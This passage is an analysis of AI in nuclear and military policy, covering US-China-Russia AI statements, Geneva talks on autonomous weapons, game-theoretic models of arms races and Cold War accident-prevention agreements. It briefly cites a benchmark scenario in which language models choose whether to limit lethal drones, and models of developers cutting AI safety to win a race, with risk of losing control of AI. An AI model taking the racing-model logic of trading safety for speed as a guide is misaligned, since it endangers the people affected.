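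By China's account, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). "Strategic stability" doesn't have its usual nuclear meaning here. Xi described the relationship as one based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026), so the plan could easily be about trade and Taiwan.

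No known joint text contains Bessent's rule. He may have described the conversation accurately, since governments leave a lot out of their public accounts. But for now the only evidence that Xi accepted the rule is an American official's word, whereas both governments published the narrower sentence of 2024. Trump himself warned in Shenzhen that regulating AI could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The simplest way to test whether both sides accept the rule would be for the two governments to publish it in both languages. They could do so in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

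### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons.

The members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including the United States, Russia and China, can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch and its partners blame years of stalemate on states that have used the rule to block progress. The argument for the rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. In 1997, governments frustrated with the convention's rules on mines negotiated a full ban outside the convention, and none of the three great powers has joined it.

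Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn these elements into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

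After talks that ran into the early morning of 21 November, the conference chose a weaker course, giving the experts two years to work on an instrument and leaving its legal status open. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". A mandate to negotiate would have implied that governments were ready to bargain over commitments, whereas experts can develop a text without their governments promising to accept any of it.

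A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The mandate does not rule out such an instrument, but the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so any member that opposes binding rules will still be able to block them.

Estimates of support for a treaty vary. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) counts nearly 100 countries in favour of binding rules, while the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the figure above 100. The Red Cross says 163 states backed a UN resolution in October that called for negotiations. Part of the gap is probably because "instrument" can mean a political declaration as well as a treaty, so a government could support the resolution without wanting to be legally bound.

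### Where the three countries stand on autonomous weapons

The United States opposed binding rules in Geneva. Its complaint to the General Assembly about "centralized control" was about military AI as a whole, but the same reasoning would apply to a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon now sets its own standard of human judgment and can revise it when it likes, and a treaty would limit that freedom.

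Russia has long argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons need no new rules because existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It also used procedure to slow the conference. The News International reports that Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia resisted stricter limits. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members were applying the convention, according to A News.

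Russia does support rules for AI in other forums. In late November a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI development by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) quotes the diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, who described AI as "a technology for all and a technology for good". The resolution explicitly excludes military use, so it will not restrict weapons even if the full Assembly passes it. The Assembly is due to consider it in December.

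China's position is the hardest to pin down. It abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia opposed. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and gave them five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
- There is "impossibility for termination" once they start.
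- They kill indiscriminately.
- They can learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading of China's proposal, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions. A simple buried landmine meets the first four, because it is lethal, explodes without a human decision, can't be stopped remotely and can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It doesn't learn, however, so it would fall outside the category. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would also fall outside it if, for instance, it had an off switch or could distinguish tanks from buses. China would class other autonomous weapons as "acceptable", provided that they remain under human control. The protection offered by the proposal would therefore depend mostly on what China means by control.

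The three countries could accept a Chinese-style ban without giving up much, so it might pass, though its value is doubtful for the same reason. It would at least establish that some autonomous weapons are illegal, but governments might treat all the others as approved.

### What the agreements leave out

In the table, "yes" means that a text's wording covers the subject. The text may still be non-binding, and compliance with it may be hard to verify.

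| Text | Accepted by | AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning and advice | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | United States | Yes | Probably | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | Yes | No | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | None of the three | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | All three | No | No | No |
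| Bessent's account, 2026 | United States; China has not confirmed it | Probably | No | Only in "major" actions |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | All three | No | No | Yes, but the rules don't exist yet |

The largest gap is in early warning and decision support. Only the 2022 promise and resolution 80/23 cover them, and neither Russia nor China supports either one. The two texts also set no standard for the software, such as how developers should test it or whether two sensors may share it.

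Russia has not accepted any joint text that mentions both AI and nuclear weapons, although it has the largest warhead inventory of the three. The Biden–Xi sentence would be an obvious one for Russia to endorse, since it doesn't require a country to reveal anything about its warning systems or remove AI from them.

The agreements also do little about conventional threats to nuclear forces. None of them restricts the use of drones to attack early-warning radars or the use of unarmed vessels to follow missile submarines, and a treaty negotiated in Geneva might not either.

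The three-power dialogue could cover any of these subjects, since "reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include them. At the summit, Xi called for regular high-level exchanges and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He didn't mention warning software in the reported remarks. By 4 December, the three governments had not announced a first meeting.

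## Is the arms race zero-sum?

In a zero-sum contest, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Chess is zero-sum because one player can win only if the other loses, so the players have nothing to bargain about. Trump said in September that he would rather not share American work on AI with China while the United States was ahead. That would be a sound policy if the arms race between the two countries were zero-sum.

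An arms race between nuclear powers is not zero-sum, because some outcomes are worse for everyone. If faulty warning software started a war that neither government wanted, both would lose. Both also lose, though less, when they spend money on arms that leave neither better off. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memo of 1903 about a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author wrote that if Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". He still favoured building, because it would be much worse if Russia built alone. Jervis points out that the memo left out the possibility that neither country would build.

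Parts of the arms race can be nearly zero-sum. If a drone can find a mobile missile launcher, the drone's owner gains about as much in a war as the launcher's owner loses. But both countries lose if fear of losing those launchers leads to a mistaken launch.

### The security dilemma

Many of the things a country does to protect itself make other countries less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. A homeowner can fit better locks without threatening the neighbours, but weapons bought for defence can usually be used to attack too. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but Germany had some reason to fear that navy because it could seize German trade and colonies. Britain also had some reason to fear the fleet Germany built, which the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw as an invasion threat.

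If the US Navy buys uncrewed vessels to protect its ships from attack submarines, the same problem arises, because the vessels could also trail Chinese missile submarines and might need only a software update to do so.

The security dilemma gets worse when leaders don't recognise it. A government that assumes its rival knows its weapons are defensive will take the rival's build-up as proof of aggression. Jervis notes the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

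### Racing once, or again and again

Game theorists often reduce an arms race to two players who each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing might mean deploying a swarm that hunts mobile missiles. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one player, and higher numbers are better.

| | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
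| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the players choose once, at the same time, and nobody can enforce a promise. If the rival holds back, a player gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the dominant strategy because it is better in both cases. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Their combined payoff is 2 instead of 6, whereas in a zero-sum game the total would be the same whatever they chose.

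*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on game-theory scenarios, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister negotiates over drones that can kill without human confirmation. In the published example, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the drones and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. But the benchmark's designers wrote the payoffs, so the scenario isn't evidence that real talks on autonomous weapons have this structure.

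The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which is a smaller but safer meal. Mutual restraint is everyone's favourite outcome in this game, and the only reason to race is fear that the rival will. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4p, and racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when:

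4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), so p ≥ 2/3

A government that is only 60% sure its rival will show restraint should race, even though it would prefer an agreement. How sure it needs to be depends heavily on the payoff for restraining itself alone. If that payoff were 1 instead of 0, the government would need to be only 50% sure. If it were −10, it would need to be 92% sure. Jervis considers fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A second-strike force reduces that fear, because a country that can retaliate after any attack can tolerate being cheated for a while.

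If both sides racing is the worst outcome for each, the arms race becomes a game of Chicken, in which a player who is sure the rival will race does better to back down. Each side therefore gains by seeming unable to back down, which gives governments a reason to automate retaliation or pretend they have. Promising to keep humans in control of retaliation would give up that bargaining tool, so some military planners may see it as a concession.

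Countries don't choose just once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can restrain itself for as long as the other does and race for ever after it discovers cheating. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value that a player puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. With the payoffs in the table:

Restrain: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

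Cheat: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

This assumes that the rival discovers the cheating after one round. If discovery takes four rounds, the cheater collects 5 four times before its payoff falls to 1:

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ⁴) + δ⁴, so δ⁴ ≥ 0.5 and δ ≥ 0.84

δ⁴ is the present value of a payoff that arrives when the rival finds out. Restraint therefore holds only if leaders value payoffs at that point at least half as much as payoffs today. Suppose a round is a year, and a leader has a 30% chance each year of losing office and cares about nothing that happens afterwards. The leader's discount factor is then 0.7, so the rival would have to discover cheating in a little under two years for restraint to hold.

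Software makes this condition hard to meet. A government could install forbidden targeting software and hide it for years, or remove it before an inspection. If the other country took 20 rounds to discover the cheating, δ would have to be about 0.97, and if it never did, no amount of patience would be enough. Inspectors might also mistake a programming error for cheating, and carrying out the threat to race forever would then end an agreement that both countries were keeping. A milder response would let the agreement survive such mistakes, but it would also deter cheating less.

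Negotiators can instead choose rules that a side would gain little by breaking. If the payoff from racing alone were 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold for cooperation with a four-round delay would fall from 0.84 to 0.67. For a similar reason, Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large deal into several small ones, so that each side can check the other's behaviour before it risks much.

These thresholds depend on invented payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), warns against putting much weight on the payoffs in its own game beyond their order. That order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but not to tell whether the required trust is 50% or 92%. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games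 are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The two games are still useful for identifying what an agreement would have to change.

### Trading safety for speed

Racing can also make the weapons less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

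A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity, assumed to be the same between all teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can match the leader's score by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ, or it can stay behind and expect s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which its rival gains nothing by overtaking. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

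For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Less enmity also makes the race safer. So does a larger µ, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Making every team's capabilities public is safer than private knowledge in the second row but more dangerous in the third.

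This is consistent with the repeated game because the two results concern different information. Restraint in the repeated game depends on knowing whether a rival is keeping a rule, while the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes from knowing who is ahead. An inspector could easily learn both, which is one reason inspection conflicts with secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

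The percentages don't apply to military AI, where there is no single finishing line. Poor warning software could also cause a disaster for a country that was losing the race. But countries still have an incentive to cut corners. Hegseth wrote in a memo to commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said the Pentagon now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. In both remarks Hegseth treats delay as the larger danger, though neither shows that anyone has skipped a safety test.

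### Three countries, unequal arsenals and domestic politics

A third country makes restraint harder in all of these games. Suppose that restraint in the stag hunt is worthwhile only if both rivals also show restraint, and that they decide independently. A government would then need to be about 82% sure of each rival to be about two-thirds sure of both (0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 2/3). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raises the risk in the table's first row from 50% to 67% when no team knows any team's capabilities, and from 67% to 75% when every team knows all of them.

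The three countries also cannot each be as strong as the other two combined. By the SIPRI chapter's stockpile figures, the United States would need 5,020 warheads to match Russia and China together. Russia would then need 5,640 to match that larger American stockpile plus China's, and the United States would need 6,260 to catch up again. No government has announced such a goal, but some of this reasoning already affects arms control between the United States and Russia. Perry World House lists American worries about China's build-up, along with the war in Ukraine, among the main obstacles to extending New START, which China never joined.

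The standard games also give both players the same payoffs, which doesn't fit these arsenals. China has fewer warheads to lose, so unilateral restraint could hurt it more. If the payoff for unilateral restraint were −4 for China and 0 for the United States, China would have to be 86% sure that the United States would also show restraint, while the United States would have to be only 67% sure of China. Beijing could therefore reject an agreement even if both countries made the same promise.

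Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, studied two unequal countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work. They found that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the countries are nearly level. When the gap is larger, the leader may prefer to pause while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

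Governments aren't single players either. Firms sell weapons, armed services want budgets, and politicians want to look strong. If these interests add 1 to a leader's payoff from racing in the stag hunt, racing alone is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint. Restraint is then no better than racing, even if the leader is certain that the rival will cooperate. If the bonus is between 1 and 2, the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma instead, although the foreign threat hasn't changed. Above 2, the leader would prefer a race to mutual restraint. Domestic politics can also favour restraint, when voters would rather spend the money on something else.

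### Is there a decisive advantage to win?

Some leaders could reasonably see the race as winner-takes-all. A country that could destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest could dictate terms and stop the rival from ever catching up. The loser would have no later chance to punish cheating, so the repeated game would become a one-shot game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even a rival's friendly intentions would offer little assurance, because its leaders can't bind their successors.

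*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. In this model, a country that slows down to improve safety loses security if its rival keeps going. When ψ = 1, the contest over security is zero-sum because the two countries' security levels add up to zero.

American officials have believed something like this before. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters replied that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". Today's policy has similar goals, and the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, begins its AI strategy with Trump's order to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI.

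The equation leaves out any loss that both countries share. If each also lost D in an accidental war, their payoffs would no longer add up to zero, and both would gain from making such a war less likely. Leaders who think only about relative power ignore a large part of their own interest.

A technological lead is also hard to turn into a military one. Participants in a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* questioned whether this happens automatically. Perry World House adds that armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than the technology changes. To gain a decisive advantage, a country would have to keep its lead through this delay, overcome its rival's countermeasures and deal with the submarines that remain at sea. A disarming strike is therefore unlikely to succeed for now. But governments act on the danger they perceive, so fear of a future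 breakthrough can still drive a race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is worthwhile only if the technology gives a decisive military advantage, but that the risks of war and of losing control of the AI are greatest in that case. It questions whether racing makes sense even then, and therefore considers the race a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best if they cooperate.

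Whether that is right depends on how bad and how likely a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of the choice, a country is certain to win the race if it runs and gains nothing if it pauses. If catastrophe is C times as bad as success is good, the country should pause only if 0.15C is greater than 0.85, so C must be above about 5.7. Human extinction would presumably be that bad. But the 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, and a leader who thought the risk was 1% would pause only if C were above 99. Roussel and colleagues' preprint also has authors from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. None of these figures measures the risk from drones or missile-warning software.

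Some restraints give up no useful advantage, which is the better reply to the winner-takes-all case. The United States is safer if Russian radars work well, because a false alarm in Russia could trigger a launch that kills Americans. Keeping separate software for satellites and radars costs money, but it helps a country even if its rivals don't do it. The same is largely true of keeping a person in charge of the launch decision, at least for a country whose weapons can survive a first strike. These choices are not prisoner's dilemmas, because restraint is the better option whatever the rival does.

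Other restraints require a country to give up something it values. A country that promised not to deploy drones against mobile missiles could lose a useful military option, and one that relied on launch on warning might object to slower decisions. Because restraints differ in how much each side gives up, the United States could compete with China over drone swarms and still agree on rules for early warning.

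### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced without warning that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in battle) and remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin renewed them after the Soviet Union collapsed, all without a treaty. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, estimate that the two countries cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than under any treaty.

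Circumstances in 1991 were unusually favourable. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments feared losing control of its weapons. The United States also had less need for nuclear weapons overseas, so Bush could withdraw many of them whatever Moscow did. That makes the 1991 withdrawals closer to the restraints that gave up no advantage than to a prisoner's dilemma.

The two countries moved quickly because they did without data exchanges, inspections and agreed starting numbers. They also disagreed about "central storage", where some of the withdrawn weapons were supposed to go. The Americans took it to mean places far from missile, naval and air bases. The Russians meant any site run by the responsible department of their defence ministry, even one on a naval base. The term "human control" could easily cause the same kind of dispute.

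Gorbachev had proposed turning the promises into a verifiable treaty, but the United States wasn't ready to negotiate one. In 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the promises, yet Sokov and Potter think it probably finished the promised cuts two or three years later. In 2018 Russia said the initiatives remained fully relevant. The official claims are hard to interpret, because a reported cut of 75% means little without a starting number. The reductions were still large by any outside estimate, so countries can keep promises made without inspections even after the political conditions that led to them have changed.

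Software is a harder case because a government could reverse a change to its warning software in minutes, whereas putting a warhead back on a ship takes work. Reciprocal announcements would probably work better for actions that other countries can see, such as keeping uncrewed vessels away from a submarine base.

Russia may also be reluctant. Sokov and Potter wrote in 2018 that Moscow distrusted informal arrangements and would probably be the main obstacle to repeating 1991. In 2013 it rejected Barack Obama's proposal for a joint declaration lowering New START's limit to about 1,000 warheads, because it also wanted to discuss missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Its attitude may have changed since. The Quincy Institute reports that Russia has not withdrawn Putin's one-year offer on New START's limits, which would also work without a treaty.

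## Which Cold War agreements dealt with accidents and false alarms?

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements on what to do when something went wrong with their forces, or looked as if it had. The agreements required the two countries to exchange messages, keep their ships apart and announce missile tests in advance, but did not limit weapons. Some have remained in force after every treaty that capped the two countries' nuclear missiles ended. Because the agreements deal with mistakes, they are a closer precedent for AI in early warning than those treaties are.

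### Messages between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev bargained through diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed messages by many hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what he wanted. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) describes the hotline that followed as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

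The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) set up the hotline and required each government to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The link connected teletype machines, which print text, rather than telephones. A second agreement in 1971 added satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. Fax machines had replaced the teletypes by 1986, and email followed in 2008. The hotline was still running when Miller wrote.

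Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. These helped to arrange a ceasefire, but in one of them Kosygin threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson responded by moving a fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used the hotline "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Leaders have used the hotline for threats as well as reassurance, though Miller still considers it worth having as insurance.

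The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War also relies on leaders talking to each other. It grew out of a Soviet proposal that the two countries renounce using nuclear weapons against each other, which Kissinger thought unacceptable. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev instead signed a much vaguer promise to refrain from threats and force, and to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a nuclear conflict seemed possible. Four months later, during another Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev threatened to intervene alone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without consulting him. The agreement has no expiry date and is still in force, but what happened in that crisis gives little reason to rely on it.

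### Reporting a strange signal

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement has the most to do with warning systems. No single accident led to it. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, trace it to the early talks on limiting strategic arms (SALT), where the Americans proposed that each side report nuclear accidents and interference with its early-warning systems. The agreement contains four main duties:

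- Each country maintains whatever safeguards it considers necessary against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.
- It notifies the other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.
- It notifies the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, and this could create a risk of nuclear war.
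- It announces missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The third duty would suit AI errors because it applies whatever the cause of the strange signal turns out to be.

However, the word "unidentified" leaves a large gap. The displays in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 showed missiles, not unknown objects. If officers believed such a display, they would think the country they had to notify was attacking them, and if they didn't, they might decide there was no risk of war to report. A classifier with no label for unfamiliar objects would widen the gap, because it would never identify an object as unfamiliar.

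Each government also judges for itself whether an event is serious enough to report, and it is unclear whether either has ever reported one under the agreement. The agreement was in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters. *From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the Shenzhen summit, notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of their Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk.

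### Ships, aircraft and yearly meetings

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that met American ships worldwide. Crews on both sides harassed each other's ships, including by forcing them off course. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near an American aircraft carrier off Norway. Moscow accepted the invitation only in November 1970, after a serious collision that April. Naval staff then settled the text of the agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

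The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 forbids ships from interfering with the other navy's formations, simulating attacks on its ships or shining lights at their bridges. The navies use agreed signals and give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger others. They also exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them. A 1973 protocol also bans simulated attacks on the other side's non-military ships. At American insistence, the agreement contains no rules for encounters between submarines.

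The two navies have kept up their yearly meetings through periods of tension, but they have missed more of them than the agreement's admirers claim. Alberque and colleagues count only three missed years, 1994, 2004 and 2014. But the pandemic also prevented the 2020 meeting, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S., Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021), and the U.S. Naval Institute mentions breaks of several years. The navies did meet in 2016, when they had no other regular contact because of Russia's annexation of Crimea, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported. The last publicly announced meeting appears to have been in Moscow in May 2021. Delegations had marked the agreement's fortieth anniversary with vodka, but Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) predicted no such celebration for the fiftieth, with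 Russia at war in Ukraine.

It is hard to tell how many collisions the agreement has prevented. Russian aircraft have kept flying dangerously low over American warships in the Baltic and Black seas. But the review lets naval officers complain regularly to the people responsible, without involving presidents or foreign ministers. Alberque and colleagues think this relative distance from politics may explain why the agreement has lasted.

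### Notices before launches

In 1983 a working group in the US Congress proposed crisis control centres in Washington and Moscow. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to the more modest Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notifications around the clock. The agreement gives the centres no role in managing crises, but ECFR notes that on 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure the Kremlin that its defensive measures weren't aimed at Russia.

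In 2013 the two countries decided to use the same link for information about cyber incidents, which is probably the closest precedent for a channel on AI. They suspended the accompanying working group after the crisis in Ukraine began.

Since 1988 the centres have also carried notices of missile launches. Each side must give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The 1971 agreement covered only launches in the other side's direction. No particular accident prompted the 1988 agreement either. Negotiators took the measure out of the unfinished talks on a strategic arms treaty in mid-May 1988, and their governments signed it on 31 May.

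The 1988 launch notification agreement has proved durable. After Putin suspended New START in 2023, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov promised that Russia would keep sending launch notices, according to Interfax's *Russian-U.S. Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 still valid*. Alberque and colleagues report that Russia notified the United States in 2024 before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

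Self-interest explains much of this record. A country that tests a missile wants its notice to reach its rival, because a rival that mistakes the test for an attack will retaliate. No inspections are needed to make sure the country gives notice. A government could disguise an attack as a test, but a disarming strike would need hundreds of missiles, and notice of one would do little to hide it.

The 1988 agreement did not prevent the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, because it doesn't cover other countries or research rockets. Norway had sent its own notice, but it didn't reach the Russian radar crew. A notice helps only if it reaches the officers or software interpreting the signal.

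### The centre for the millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have misread 2000 as 1900. Experts worried that this error, known as Y2K, would make a satellite component, a radar or a data link fail and cause a false warning of an attack. They didn't expect it to launch missiles. To guard against a false warning, the United States and Russia set up a temporary centre at an air force base in Colorado Springs, where their officers could watch for launches together.

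Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). They received data from NORAD and had a secure telephone line to Moscow. If NORAD detected a launch, the crew would pass on seven facts, including the time, the direction, the number of missiles and where they were likely to land. Joint shifts began on 30 December 1999 and were due to continue until 15 January.

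Political disputes nearly stopped the project. Talks on what data to share broke down in spring 1999, when NATO was bombing Serbia. Moscow and Washington were also arguing about Russia's war in Chechnya, but 19 Russian officers took part over the New Year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. Before midnight on 31 December, the crews saw Russia fire three Scud missiles at Chechnya. The missiles' range was too short to fall within the centre's remit, but seeing the launches showed the Russian officers that the American data was live.

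The centre opened on time and its crews worked together, but no false alarm is known to have tested it. Only the United States shared electronic data. Russia refused to, although its officers could report by telephone. Some analysts suspected that Russia didn't want Americans to learn how far its warning system had decayed.

One-way data is also less reassuring when tension is high. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from one sensor meant a 91% chance of attack, or odds of about 10 to 1, and an independent sensor that showed nothing cut the chance to 9%. Now suppose that a Russian radar sounds the alarm and the American feed shows nothing. The Russian commander thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States, if it were attacking, would doctor the feed. The odds of attack become:

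10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) / 0.999 ≈ 1.1 to 1

That is a 52% chance of attack. If the commander puts the chance that the feed was doctored at 50%, the chance of attack is 83%. On an ordinary day, the same alarm means about a 1% chance of attack, and the feed would cut that to about 0.1% even with a 10% chance of doctoring. A shared feed therefore protects well against a computer fault in quiet times, but poorly once leaders expect a war.

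### The centre that never opened

In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that the United States and Russia would exchange warning data continuously. In June 2000 the two governments signed an agreement on a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. They planned to convert an old schoolhouse for $7 million by June 2001, using the Y2K centre as a model, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have run it.

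Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), both countries would supply a joint centre with data from their own satellites and radars, in near real time if possible, without revealing which sensor it came from. The centre would also help resolve "possible ambiguous situations" in either side's warning data. It would first cover intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, then add shorter-range ones in two later phases. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports Bruce Blair's estimate that the two warning systems would perform 20 to 70 per cent better together than alone.

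The memorandum did not settle taxes on the centre or liability for any damage. It also forbade construction until the two governments had agreed on liability, which effectively gave each a veto.

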